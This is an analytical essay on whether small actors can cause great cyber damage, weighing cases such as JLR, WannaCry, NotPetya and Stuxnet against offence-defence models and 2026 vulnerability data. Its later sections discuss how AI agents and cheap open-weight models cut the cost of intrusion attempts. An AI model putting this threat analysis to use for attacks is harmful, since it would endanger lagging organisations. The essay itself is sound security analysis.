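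A good part of that £1.9 billion was a forecast. The Centre's model put the loss to JLR's British manufacturing at £108 million for each week without production, or £540 million over five weeks. The Centre assumed that output would then rise in a straight line from 8 October to early January. On that assumption, JLR would lose an average of half its normal output for nearly 13 weeks, equivalent to more than six full weeks of production. That adds almost £700 million, before allowing for any production made up later. The assumed recovery therefore accounts for more of JLR's manufacturing loss than the shutdown does, and the Centre made the estimate when the recovery had barely started. The figure also excludes losses abroad. It is reasonable only as an estimate of the order of magnitude.

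In June 2026 a *New York Times* investigation, republished as The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026), reported that investigators now blamed Russian hackers for the JLR attack. The attack had at first looked like the best evidence yet for the damage premise. A group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters claimed it, and it came soon after the attacks on the retailers, so many people assumed that the same sort of teenagers had stopped the country's largest carmaker.

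The evidence for a state's involvement is suggestive. Muncaster (2026), in *Russian Hackers Accused of Destructive Attack on Jaguar Land Rover*, quotes security experts who point out that the attackers apparently never demanded a ransom, used novel ransomware, and struck just before a new vehicle launch. JLR's security chief at the time said the attackers hadn't used social engineering, Scattered Spider's usual method. But he also said the attackers had asked him not to involve the police, which sounds more like extortion.

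The Next Web's *Russian hackers were behind the Jaguar Land Rover attack* (2026) reports that investigators could not say whether the hackers worked for the Russian government. Leiserson (2026) complained in *What's in a Norm?* that the British government had still not named a culprit by July. JLR is by far the largest recent small-actor case if a few Russian criminals acted on their own, but it is no evidence for the damage premise if an intelligence agency was responsible. A Jordanian hacker known as "Rey" reportedly broke into part of JLR's network separately, so a small actor may well have got in without stopping the factories.

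### Two attacks by states and one accident

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing that let an attacker run code on a remote machine without anyone there clicking on anything. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier.

WannaCry, a worm that combined EternalBlue with ransomware, began spreading on 12 May 2017 and infected more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries. It disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts, and hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old British researcher, stopped most of the spread within hours when he registered a web address that the worm checked before running. The risk-modelling firm Cyence put the losses at up to $4 billion, while the ransoms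 came to roughly $140,000. The American and British governments attributed WannaCry to North Korea.

NotPetya followed in June. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back. The same governments attributed it to Russian military intelligence, which had aimed it at Ukraine. It also crippled the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and many other companies with offices or suppliers in Ukraine, and it reached Russian companies too. Maersk rebuilt about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. The White House estimated total damage at $10 billion.

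These two cases don't fit either side of the argument neatly. Both were state operations, so they don't directly support a claim about small actors. But once EternalBlue was public, anyone could get the most expensive part of WannaCry for free, and the rest required little more skill than Slammer had. A small group could probably have built WannaCry. Criminals did use EternalBlue, but many used it to install software that mines cryptocurrency on other people's machines, which earns the most when nobody notices it. It is harder to imagine an amateur building NotPetya, since its makers first had to take over a software company's update system and keep their access hidden.

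On 19 July 2024, a faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent to its own protective software accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. No attacker was involved. Airlines grounded flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines one at a time, and nearly all the computers were running again within about ten days. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest American companies alone, excluding Microsoft.

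On these figures, a mistake at one supplier therefore did more damage than any attack here except NotPetya. This fits Rees's argument about interdependence. It also means that a large loss is better evidence of how many organisations relied on what broke than of the skill or size of whoever broke it.

### Looking for a larger case in 2026

It is hard to tell whether 2026 has produced a bigger small-actor attack, because most of the year's best-known incidents lack loss estimates. *10 Major Cyberattacks And Data Breaches In 2026 (So Far)* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the data-extortion group ShinyHunters had ties to more than half of the confirmed "mega-breaches" up to the end of May. But stealing many people's records is a different sort of harm from stopping a factory, and its cost is much harder to estimate. The attack that wiped data at the medical technology company Stryker was more like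 the JLR attack, but it had links to Iran, so it may not have been the work of a small actor.

The year's largest figure for people exposed came from a breach of Canvas, a teaching platform that more than 8,000 institutions use. The attackers claimed to have data on 275 million people. Public filings confirmed about 18,400, according to *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* (Stevenson, 2026). The real number is probably well above 18,400, since only 15 filings mention the breach, but nobody has verified the attackers' claim. One widely used count still included the 275 million, which made up nearly 80% of all the exposures it recorded for the first half of the year.

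### The cases compared

The table leaves out deaths, because nobody has confirmed any from these incidents.

| Incident | Attackers and resources | Who made the tools | Target | Estimated loss and source | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | One student | Himself | Perhaps 6,000 machines | $100,000 to $10m (contemporary estimates) | Days |
| Mafiaboy, 2000 | One 15-year-old with hijacked computers | Others | Yahoo, eBay, Amazon, CNN | $7.5m (prosecutor) or $1.2bn (Yankee Group) | Hours |
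| Dyn, 2016 | A few people, one under 18, with a botnet | Three men aged about 20 | Sony's network, by way of Dyn | $2.7m (Sony, own revenue only) | About a day |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Unknown number of criminals | DarkSide | Fuel pipeline | $4.4m ransom, no reliable total | Restart after 5 days |
| Lapsus$, 2021–22 | A small group, largely teenagers, with phones and stolen passwords | Little custom software | Nvidia, Microsoft, Rockstar and others | $5m (Rockstar only) | Most kept operating |
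| TfL, 2024 | Two teenagers and unknown others, with laptops | Not established | London's transport operator | £29m (National Crime Agency) | Months for some services |
| M&S and Co-op, 2025 | Scattered Spider | DragonForce | Two retailers | £270m to £440m (Cyber Monitoring Centre) | Over six weeks for M&S's online orders |
| JLR, 2025 | Russian hackers, state role unknown | Unknown | Carmaker and its suppliers | £1.9bn (Cyber Monitoring Centre) | Five-week halt, then a gradual restart |
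| WannaCry, 2017 | North Korea | North Korea and the NSA | Over 200,000 machines | Up to $4bn (Cyence) | Days to weeks |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Russian military intelligence | Russia and the NSA | Ukraine, then multinationals | $10bn (White House) | Weeks |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | None | CrowdStrike, by mistake | 8.5 million machines | $5.4bn (Parametrix, large US firms) | About ten days for most |

The damage premise holds if "great damage" means serious disruption to a large organisation. Individuals and small groups have caused such disruption repeatedly over more than three decades, and most of them were young and had little money. They usually borrowed or rented their tools, which fits the cost premise. But the largest loss in the table that we can attribute to a small group with any confidence, the one at M&S and Co-op, has an upper estimate of about $580 million. NotPetya cost 17 times that.

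The damage also has to be judged against the size of the target. Losing a third of its annual profit to an attack is severe for a retailer, but even the £1.9 billion cost of the JLR attack was less than a tenth of 1% of Britain's annual output. These cases show that small actors can hurt big companies and public services, but none comes close to great damage to a state or a whole population, which are also large targets under the premise.

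Attackers rarely got the effect they wanted. Morris meant his worm to spread quietly, DarkSide's customers caused a fuel shortage while seeking a ransom, an attempt to disrupt people's gaming took down Twitter, and a Russian attack also hit Russian companies. Some writers find this more worrying, because a small actor can do more harm than he planned. They are right about disruption, but an attacker who can't predict what his attack will do can't count on it to cause enormous harm, and most of the unintended damage was widespread but repairable.

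Much of the damage at Colonial, TfL and JLR came from the victims shutting down their own systems because they couldn't tell how far the intruders had got. This makes small attackers more powerful in one respect, since they only need to make the owner unsure. But owners generally choose a shutdown they can reverse, and they do it to avoid something worse.

No deaths from WannaCry have been confirmed, partly because of how deaths are recorded. If a cancelled appointment leads to a death months later, the certificate will name the disease. Saira Ghafur and colleagues at Imperial College London compared hospital data from the week of WannaCry with other weeks and found no rise in mortality, but a study like that can miss a few deaths or late ones. Other attacks have contributed to deaths. In 2025, a London hospital trust confirmed that a long wait for a blood test, caused by a 2024 ransomware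 attack on its laboratory supplier, had been one factor in a patient's death. Few deaths have been linked to cyberattacks, but the true number is almost certainly higher.

### How far famous cases can mislead

People remember these incidents because they were extreme, so they are a biased sample of attacks. Stevenson reports that the insurer Travelers counted 7,561 organisations that ransomware gangs had named on their websites in the first nine months of 2026. That count covers only some of the victims, generally ones that refused to pay, and hardly any of them became national news. Attempts are far more common. The security company Check Point recorded an average of 2,550 a week against each organisation it monitored in October, many of them automated scans that led to nothing.

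How much failed attacks matter depends on the claim. The damage premise is about what small actors can do, so one good example, such as the disruption at TfL, is enough to support it, however many other attacks fail. But people often go from "a teenager did this" to "any teenager could do this", and for that second claim the failures matter a great deal. Flowers and Jubair were far from typical. The judge found that Flowers had "a very sophisticated knowledge" of hacking, and Jubair had a history of offending. The Chiswick Calendar's local report *Teenagers who hacked TfL causing millions of pounds of damage jailed* connects one of the two with a group that had targeted Nvidia and BT, as Lapsus$ did. If the same few people keep turning up in the big cases, the number of small actors who can do this may be quite low. The National Crime Agency says its action against the pair effectively halted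 Scattered Spider's crimes. The agency has an interest in saying so, but Microsoft partly supported the claim by confirming that the arrests had materially weakened the group.

Known cases are also biased toward attackers who get caught. Flowers broadcast his break-in to a small audience and kept videos of it, which gave the police plenty of evidence. Quieter criminals may have done as much without being identified. States also sometimes pose as criminals, as Russia did with NotPetya, so some attacks attributed to small groups may be the work of governments. The first error leads us to underestimate small attackers and the second to overestimate them, and nobody knows which is larger.

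Choosing different cases can also change the ranking. In May 2000 Onel de Guzman, a student in Manila, released the ILOVEYOU worm, which spread by email to millions of computers. He later said he had only wanted to steal passwords so he could get online for free. The research firm Computer Economics put the damage at $8.75 billion. That figure is unreliable, because estimates of that period relied heavily on guesses about lost working time, and nobody can check them against company accounts as they can with M&S. The full figure would put one student almost level with Russian military intelligence, and even a tenth of it would put ILOVEYOU above the retail attacks. The gap between small actors and states is therefore less certain than it appears in the table.

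### The "cyber Pearl Harbor" debate

Since the early 1990s people have warned of an "electronic" or "cyber" Pearl Harbor, a surprise computer attack that would damage a country roughly as badly as Japan's bombers damaged the US Pacific Fleet in 1941. The best-known warning came from Leon Panetta, then US defence secretary, in October 2012. He said hostile states or extremist groups could derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminate water supplies and shut down the power grid across large parts of the country.

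Nothing like that has happened. Sceptics such as the political scientist Thomas Rid, who published *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* in 2013, argue that computer attacks are mostly sabotage, spying and subversion, and are a poor way to kill people. They also complain that the prediction can't be proved wrong, because when no disaster comes, the people who predicted it say we have been lucky.

No such attack has happened in the 38 years since the Morris worm, and the usual reply is that a rare event may not have happened yet. If the chance had been 7.6% every year, the chance of 38 years without an attack would be about 5% (0.924³⁸), so the record is fairly strong evidence against a yearly risk above about 8%. It is much more informative than Rees's four-year wager. But this count treats 1988 as comparable to today, and in 1988 an attacker could not have reached a power station over the internet.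 Starting at Panetta's speech leaves 14 years, and the same test then rules out only risks above about 19%. Neither count comes close to ruling out a risk of 1% a year, which would still be well worth worrying about.

Most of the attackers in the record weren't trying to kill anybody. Extortionists want their victims alive and able to pay, so thousands of extortion attacks without a massacre are weak evidence about what attackers who want to kill could do. Attackers who wanted to do as much harm as possible provide better evidence. Russia has had both the motive and the skill to do this in Ukraine for over a decade. Its hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers there in December 2015, and engineers restored it within six hours. The full-scale invasion of 2022 brought many more attacks on Ukrainian networks, but missiles have done nearly all the lasting damage to the grid.

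This is the strongest point on the sceptics' side. If a state at war caused only hours of blackout with its best efforts against a power grid, a small group with rented tools would need something that Russia didn't have, or a much easier target. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a country with missiles has less reason to perfect cyberattacks, and Ukraine had years of practice in defending itself.

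## Whether cheap computing helps defenders as much

People who defend networks, in Ukraine and elsewhere, use the same cheap computers and freely copied software as their attackers. The defence premise is that cheap computing still helps attackers more. If it helped both sides equally, large targets might be no more exposed than before.

The usual measure is the offence-defence balance, meaning how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker. If $1 million of defence is just enough to stop an attack that costs $3 million, the balance favours the defender by three to one. The loss-to-cost ratio leaves out the cost of prevention, so it can be enormous even when the balance favours the defender. Slammer, for example, did far more damage than it cost to write, but a free patch released six months earlier could stop it completely.

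### One way in, many ways to get caught

People who think attackers have the advantage usually say that an attacker needs only one weakness while a defender must close them all. If a network has 100 possible ways in and its staff close each one with 99% reliability, the chance that they have closed all 100 is about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). With 1,000 ways in, the chance is practically zero.

That is a fair description of getting in, but an intruder who wants to steal records or encrypt files must then explore the network, gain further permissions, reach the right machines and act, and the defender needs to catch him only once along the way. If there are ten steps, each with a 20% chance that he is noticed and removed, he finishes only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

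Both calculations use invented numbers and treat each chance as independent. The second also assumes that somebody is watching for intruders. If each step has only a 1% chance of being detected, the intruder finishes 90% of the time. After attackers got into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, the company took 76 days to notice the unusual traffic (Murphy and Stone, 2025, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*).

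Defenders benefit from copying too. Microsoft had to write its patch for the EternalBlue flaw only once, and the patch protected every machine whose owner installed it. Patches even help people who haven't installed them, because a worm spreads more slowly when fewer machines are vulnerable. Defending a population against a disease is more expensive, since each dose of a vaccine has to be made and delivered. But a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw, then work out an exploit and use it on anyone who is slow to update.

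*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favors offense and nine that it favors defense. More arguments of this general kind probably won't settle which side has the advantage.

### What Stuxnet cost

Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell University, argues in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) that computer networks as a whole favour neither attackers nor defenders, and that a balance exists only for a particular operation between particular adversaries. It depends on how well each side's organisation manages complex technology and how complicated its goals are. In her view, attackers seem to have the advantage because they usually want something simple, such as a copy of some data, and because many of their victims are badly managed.

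She grants that complexity helps attackers to some extent. If a system has a vast number of flaws, the defender is unlikely to find them all before an attacker finds one. But defenders have complete access to their own systems, and a competent organisation can check software for common errors before using it, scan for flaws continually and keep everything up to date.

Slayton's main evidence is Stuxnet, which was discovered in 2010 and which she attributes to the United States and Israel. She estimated that the attackers spent hundreds of millions of dollars, while the Iranian defenders spent only tens of millions. The attack delayed Iran's nuclear programme by less than three months.

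The attackers spent most of their money on intelligence. They needed to know, for example, how the Iranians controlled pressure in the centrifuges, and computers don't generally hold such details. Much of this is tacit knowledge, practical skill that written instructions don't fully convey. Engineers pass it on in person, so an outsider needs human spies to get it.

Slayton stressed in *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017) that her cost figures were order-of-magnitude estimates. Successful intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts, which are part of the cost. She also doubted that either side cared much about the cost, since both seemed to value the Iranian programme at around $10 billion a year.

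The political scientist Jon Lindsay had already used Stuxnet to argue that serious sabotage favours strong states over weak ones. He restated the case in *A Cyber Disagreement* (Lindsay and Kello), an exchange with Lucas Kello, an international relations scholar who believes that cyber weapons have transformed security. Lindsay cites a reported $300 million that the Bush administration authorised for joint covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme. Not all of that money was for Stuxnet, but the figure also excludes the expertise and infrastructure that the American and Israeli intelligence agencies already had.

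The Stuxnet attack on Iran took years of planning and reconnaissance, even though the Iranians had left default passwords in place and ignored patches for known flaws. After Stuxnet was discovered, security experts around the world analysed it, and Iran got their analysis for free.

Kello replied that non-state actors can still do alarming harm and start a crisis that governments struggle to control. His example was the 2007 wave of attacks on Estonian websites, during which officials considered invoking NATO's collective defence clause. He also asked, "Where are all the nuclear attacks?", and thought that fear of retaliation might likewise explain why nobody had carried out a catastrophic cyberattack.

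That comparison doesn't help the asymmetry argument. Small actors are supposed to be dangerous because threats of retaliation don't work well on them. If fear of retaliation restrains states, something else must explain why small actors haven't done it either, most likely that they can't or don't want to.

Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objected that Stuxnet is probably an outlier. Slayton reasonably answered that she chose it because it was influential. Even so, one unusual case can only disprove the claim that attack is always cheaper, not establish what sabotage normally costs.

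Stuxnet was also expensive partly because its makers wanted it to stay hidden. As Lindsay points out, they chose to reduce the plant's efficiency rather than cause a catastrophic breakdown. An attacker who only wanted to break machines and didn't mind getting caught could presumably spend less, but would still have to learn how the plant worked, which Slayton identified as the main expense.

### What happens when both sides get better tools

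Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, showed that doubling spending on both attack and defence can change the balance between them. If $3 million of attack is just enough to beat $1 million of defence, $6 million may no longer be just enough to beat $2 million. In their example, a wall along half a border does little good because an invader can go around it, so the second half is worth much more than the first.

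They built a similar model for zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that an attacker knows about and the software's makers and users don't. Let N be the number of flaws in a system. The attacker puts in effort A and the defender effort D, with one unit of effort finding one flaw on average. The expected number of zero-days the attacker gets is

S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which can't exceed N. The second is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. Multiplying them gives the number that the attacker has found and the defender hasn't. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

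| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both search harder for flaws, attackers benefit at first, because the two sides rarely find the same ones. Further searching eventually helps defenders, because few flaws remain that they haven't found.

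A small actor usually puts in much less effort than the target, so the numbers in the formula should usually be unequal. If the attacker's effort is 0.5 and a well-run company's is 4, the expected number of zero-days is 0.3, and a cheap new tool that doubles everyone's effort lowers it to 0.2. If the same attacker faces a neglected company whose effort is only 1, the tool raises the expected number from 0.45 to 0.8. The same technology can therefore make one organisation safer and another less safe. In this model, further equal improvements start to favour the defender once the defender has found half the flaws. The attacker's size doesn't affect where that point is, unless he has already found all the flaws.

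The formula makes strong assumptions: the two sides find flaws independently, their discoveries grow in proportion to effort, and nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the pattern still holds if effort has diminishing returns. If both sides often find the same flaws, which is plausible when they use similar automated tools, the defender does better. But if programmers add flaws faster than the defender finds them, the stage that favours defence may never arrive.

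In the model, a flaw also becomes harmless once the defender has found it. The model covers only unknown flaws, so it doesn't apply when a teenager talks a help desk into resetting a password.

Not every technology follows this pattern. Garfinkel and Dafoe also considered missiles fired at a ship. If the defender fires one interceptor at each missile and each interceptor works 90% of the time, then on average 10 missiles produce one hit and 1,000 produce 100, assuming every missile that gets through hits. Defenders probably have no practical way to fill the sky around a ship with interceptors, so the attacker keeps gaining as both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought drone swarms might eventually favour defence but were far from sure.

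### The organisations that lag behind

Murphy and Stone argue that debates about the balance between attackers and defenders are mostly about companies like Google, which can afford the best defences and will adopt new ones quickly. Most organisations are not like that. Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for firms that depend on old software, employ too few security staff and install patches late.

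Many of these firms have avoided attack because skilled attackers are scarce and have more profitable targets. As an invented example, suppose an attack on a small firm takes $5,000 worth of skilled labour and has a one in four chance of bringing in $10,000. The expected return is $2,500, which is less than the labour costs. If the labour cost falls to $500, the attack becomes worthwhile, even though the firm is as well defended as before. Murphy and Stone expect AI to cut labour costs by doing work that used to need a person, and to shorten the time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attacks.

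A 2025 British government survey suggests that many firms are far behind on basic security. Only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication (a second check besides the password), and 19% had trained any staff in security during the previous year. Most British businesses are tiny, so these figures are a poor guide to how well large targets are defended.

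The Equifax breach is better evidence on that point. In March 2017 the company learned of a serious flaw in a component of its web applications. Staff patched the systems they knew about within days but missed an old application. Two months later, attackers whom Murphy and Stone identify as Chinese state hackers got in through it and took records on about 148 million Americans. An audit years earlier had found eight deficiencies in the company's patching and recommended automatic tools and a proper inventory of its systems, but Equifax had not acted on the advice in time. The attackers worked for a state, but a small actor could easily exploit a flaw that has been public for two months.

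Sometimes even a careful organisation can't patch a flaw. Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library, was discovered in 2014. The makers of browsers and web servers fixed their products quickly, but customers who had the library inside an industrial controller or a network device had to wait weeks for a fix from the manufacturer, and some manufacturers had gone out of business.

Murphy and Stone acknowledge that AI will help defenders. It could keep the inventory that Equifax lacked, review new code before release and spot suspicious traffic. Everyone also benefits when a big supplier fixes its products. But pre-release review comes too late for code already in use, and every company has to fit new monitoring tools to its own network.

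They therefore want lagging firms to invest before a wave of attacks, because afterwards thousands of firms would be trying to hire the same few specialists. Reform is also slow. Equifax had been working on a modernisation plan for two years before its breach. Many firms will still put off investing, partly because their customers bear much of the harm from a breach, which is a good reason for governments to set minimum standards.

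The best support for the defence premise is that some organisations are slow to adopt defences. Even an effective defence can't protect an organisation that hasn't installed it, and attackers can choose to target those organisations. Lohn notes that small organisations with thin security budgets often include providers of critical infrastructure. A small actor may therefore be able to threaten a large network through its weakest members.

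### A hundred thousand flaws

The year 2026 has been an unplanned test of what happens when finding software flaws takes much less effort. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for the year by 13 November in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public list of known vulnerabilities. Another count puts the total for all of 2025 at 48,150. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the new entries to people searching with AI.

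Some of the growth is administrative. According to Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploited flaws, more organisations are now allowed to issue CVE numbers. But the site had counted only 57,883 entries in the first eight months of the year, so roughly 40,000 must have been added in the next two and a half months. Having more issuers probably can't explain all of that.

VulnCheck puts the share of flaws that attackers exploit at about 1.4%, much the same as before. Because the total number of flaws has doubled, a steady share means twice as many exploited flaws. If 1.4% applied to both years, there would be about 670 exploited flaws for 2025 and 1,400 for 2026 so far.

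Other counts suggest a smaller rise. Zero Day Clock found that public catalogues had added 674 exploited flaws of any age in the first eight months of 2026, a pace only slightly above the 884 that *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports for all of 2025. The true increase is probably between slight and twofold. It is hard to be more precise because attackers often start exploiting a flaw long after it becomes known. According to Cisco Talos' *Patch, Track, Repeat*, 39% of the flaws added to one widely used catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025 dated from 2024 or earlier.

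The low share of flaws that attackers exploit helps defenders who can tell which flaws matter. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends choosing what to patch by looking at what attackers are exploiting, which machines they can reach and what the business would lose. A team that does this well can leave most of the 100,000 flaws for later, while a team that patches them in order of arrival will spend nearly all its time on flaws that nobody was going to use.

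Flaws found with AI don't seem unusually dangerous. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists 1,061 such flaws, and attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. According to Poireault's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026), a VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI so far helps people who study vulnerabilities more than people who exploit them. That may be right, but the 1.3% is weak evidence for it, because it covers only flaws found with AI, and attackers can also use AI to exploit flaws that people found.

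Attackers are also quick. Garrity reports that 29% of the flaws first seen in attacks in 2025 were attacked on or before the day they were published, up from 24% the year before. Prompt patching can't prevent those attacks. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*), so even the minority of British firms that promise to patch within two weeks would often be too late.

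A few attackers can launch many attacks soon after software flaws are published. On 8 November, VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in OpenEMR, free medical-records software that an estimated 100,000 providers use, and set up decoy copies of the program in seven countries. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports that the first attacks came within a day. Over 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses. Decoys can't show how many real clinics the attackers got into.

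### Found, fixed and installed

The AI company Anthropic uses its models to search for flaws in other people's software through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to VulnCheck, the programme had reported more than 23,000 findings by the middle of the year, but only 126 had become published CVE entries, and attackers had exploited one. By 9 November, 442 had been published, about 0.5% of the year's CVE entries.

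In the mid-year figures, only about one finding in 180 had become a CVE entry. Some findings may be duplicates or too minor to list, and a missing entry doesn't prove that a flaw is unfixed. But someone has to check each report and fix the real flaws, and Murphy and Stone note that a few volunteers or underfunded developers often maintain software that runs on millions of systems. In 2025 they also judged that the speed of producing fixes wasn't holding most defenders back. They had good evidence for that at the time, but the number of flaws published each year has since doubled.

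A backlog of repairs would be a problem for the optimistic half of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. A defender who has found nearly all of a system's flaws but fixed only a few is still exposed to any attacker who independently finds one of the others.

A more lasting gain for defenders might come from formal verification, in which someone writes a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property and a computer checks every step. A proof can cover every possible input, including those that testers never try. Such proofs have usually been far too expensive for ordinary software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

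Optimists expect AI to let people verify all software in this way, and Murphy and Stone accept that this may happen at some well-equipped companies. Shared libraries would be a good place to start because so many programs contain them. A proof that OpenSSL never read memory it shouldn't have would have ruled out the Heartbleed flaw before the library was released.

But a proof covers only the property it states. A proof that a library never misuses memory wouldn't show that it checks passwords correctly, and whoever changes the library has to check the proof again. Companies also have to replace the old versions they are running, and some will do so late or never. Nor would a proof about a library have prevented Scattered Spider's attack on Marks & Spencer.

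## How AI tools reduce the skill and labour an attack needs

Cheap computing gave small actors machines and free copies of other people's tools, but they still needed the skill to break into a network and had to spend hours doing it. AI systems can now supply much of that skill and labour. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on the spread of dangerous AI systems, uses this point to extend the asymmetry argument to several kinds of weapon. It describes cyberattacks as limited almost solely by expertise, whereas a group that wants a nuclear bomb would still have to pay for uranium enrichment even if the expert advice were free.

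A shortage of labour has clearly held attackers back, but "almost solely" is slightly overstated. Scattered Spider needed people who could sound convincing on the phone, and extortionists have to collect their money without getting caught.

### More logins than anyone could use

*The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) describes how two criminals breached the ride-hailing company Uber in 2016. They hired a programmer to write a script that tested leaked logins on GitHub, a site where companies store their code. More than 100,000 of the logins worked. The pair listed the organisations they could now get into, sorted them by the popularity of their websites, and found Uber at the top. They had time to use only one other set of logins before they were arrested.

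With the script, finding a way in took almost no effort, but people still had to look through a company's code, find something valuable and turn it into money. Well over 99.99% of the logins therefore went unused. Sanabria, who advises companies on security, thinks the shortage of criminals relative to targets has always protected ordinary companies.

The criminals had sorted the list, so they started with Uber, one of the most valuable targets. Many of the 100,000 unused logins probably led to small firms or to code that no thief would want. Using them all would have harmed many more companies, but the average loss would have been much smaller.

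### Floor, ceiling and scale

AI can raise the floor, letting novices carry out attacks that used to be beyond them. It can also raise the ceiling, letting experts do things no expert could do before, and increase scale, letting one person run many attempts at once. These effects have different consequences for risk, although people often group them together as "AI helps hackers".

When AI tools let novices carry out more kinds of attack, more people have the means to cause harm. This matters most to the motive premise, since part of Pinker's case was that very few of the people who might want a catastrophe have the skill to cause one. But experts could already carry out these attacks, so the worst possible attack stays the same, and defenders already know how to stop much of what novices will try.

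A higher ceiling may hardly change the number of attackers, but it makes the worst they can do more severe, which bears on the severity premise. Intelligence agencies also employ experts and can spend far more on AI than a small group can. A higher ceiling could therefore make the world more dangerous without making small actors any stronger relative to states.

Greater scale changes how many attacks there are and which targets are worth attacking. In the earlier invented example, an attacker spent $5,000 on skilled labour for a one in four chance of breaching a small firm, an average of $20,000 per success. Suppose a criminal instead uses an AI agent, a model that pursues a goal by running programs and reacting to the results without a person directing each step. If each try costs $50 and one in 50 succeeds, the agent fails far more often than the expert, but each success costs an average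 of only $2,500.

Generous, Cook and Pruet, who work at or with the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, make the same point about research in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025). They estimate that AI can generate and test a thousand ideas for a code-breaking algorithm for a few hundred dollars, so it is worth using even if each idea is far less likely to work than one from a good human team. This depends on being able to check easily whether an idea has worked. Hacking usually meets that condition, because an attacker can see whether a login has succeeded.

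Making many attempts helps most when they are spread across many targets. An agent with a 2% chance of breaking into each of 500 firms should succeed at about ten. But 500 attempts on one well-defended firm may all fail if the agent lacks a skill the attack requires.

More attacks can also mean a larger worst-case loss, even if attackers become no more skilled. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with shape parameter α, the largest loss from n attacks typically grows in proportion to n^(1/α). Ten times as many attacks would make the largest loss about three times as big if α is 2, and nearly seven times as big if α is 1.2. This assumes the extra attacks resemble the old ones. If they mostly hit small firms that attackers used to ignore, the largest loss may barely change.

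### Who gets a new capability first

Small actors don't generally get new AI capabilities first. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the training of a model as two conversions:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent on computing for training. The function f_h converts that money into a number of operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The function f_a converts those operations into the model's performance, p, and improves as researchers find better algorithms.

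As both functions improve, a given level of performance costs less, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect. This benefits the largest investors too, so they usually reach a new capability first and stay ahead while everyone else gains capabilities the leaders already had.

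Pilz and colleagues suggest that the companies with the best models could use those models to find vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. But this would do little to protect the lagging firms that Murphy and Stone describe, because a cheap model may already be good enough to break into their unpatched servers.

In its simplest form, the model also assumes that people can use only AI systems they train themselves. Hardly any small actor could train a leading system, since GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, but Pilz and colleagues point out that small actors can rent access to one or download one. Some companies publish their systems' weights, the numbers that determine how a system behaves. Anyone with the hardware can then run and alter these open-weight systems. Publishing the weights gives everybody the product of a large investment at once, much as the leak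 of EternalBlue did.

### How fast the price falls and how far open models lag

The best recent figures for hacking come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two pairs of models on the cost of tasks that both models solved every time. In one pair, the cost per task fell 45-fold in five months, from $12.50 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. In the other, it fell only 2.5-fold in four months, from $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6 to $6.12 for the open-weight GLM-5.2.

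The ratios vary too much to give a reliable annual rate, and they are based on advertised prices, which may differ from the real cost of running a model. The cheapest model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched Opus 4.5 on short tasks, but on a long attack against a simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model that was already seven months old. Still, the price of a given level of skill seems to be falling much faster than the price of computing ever did.

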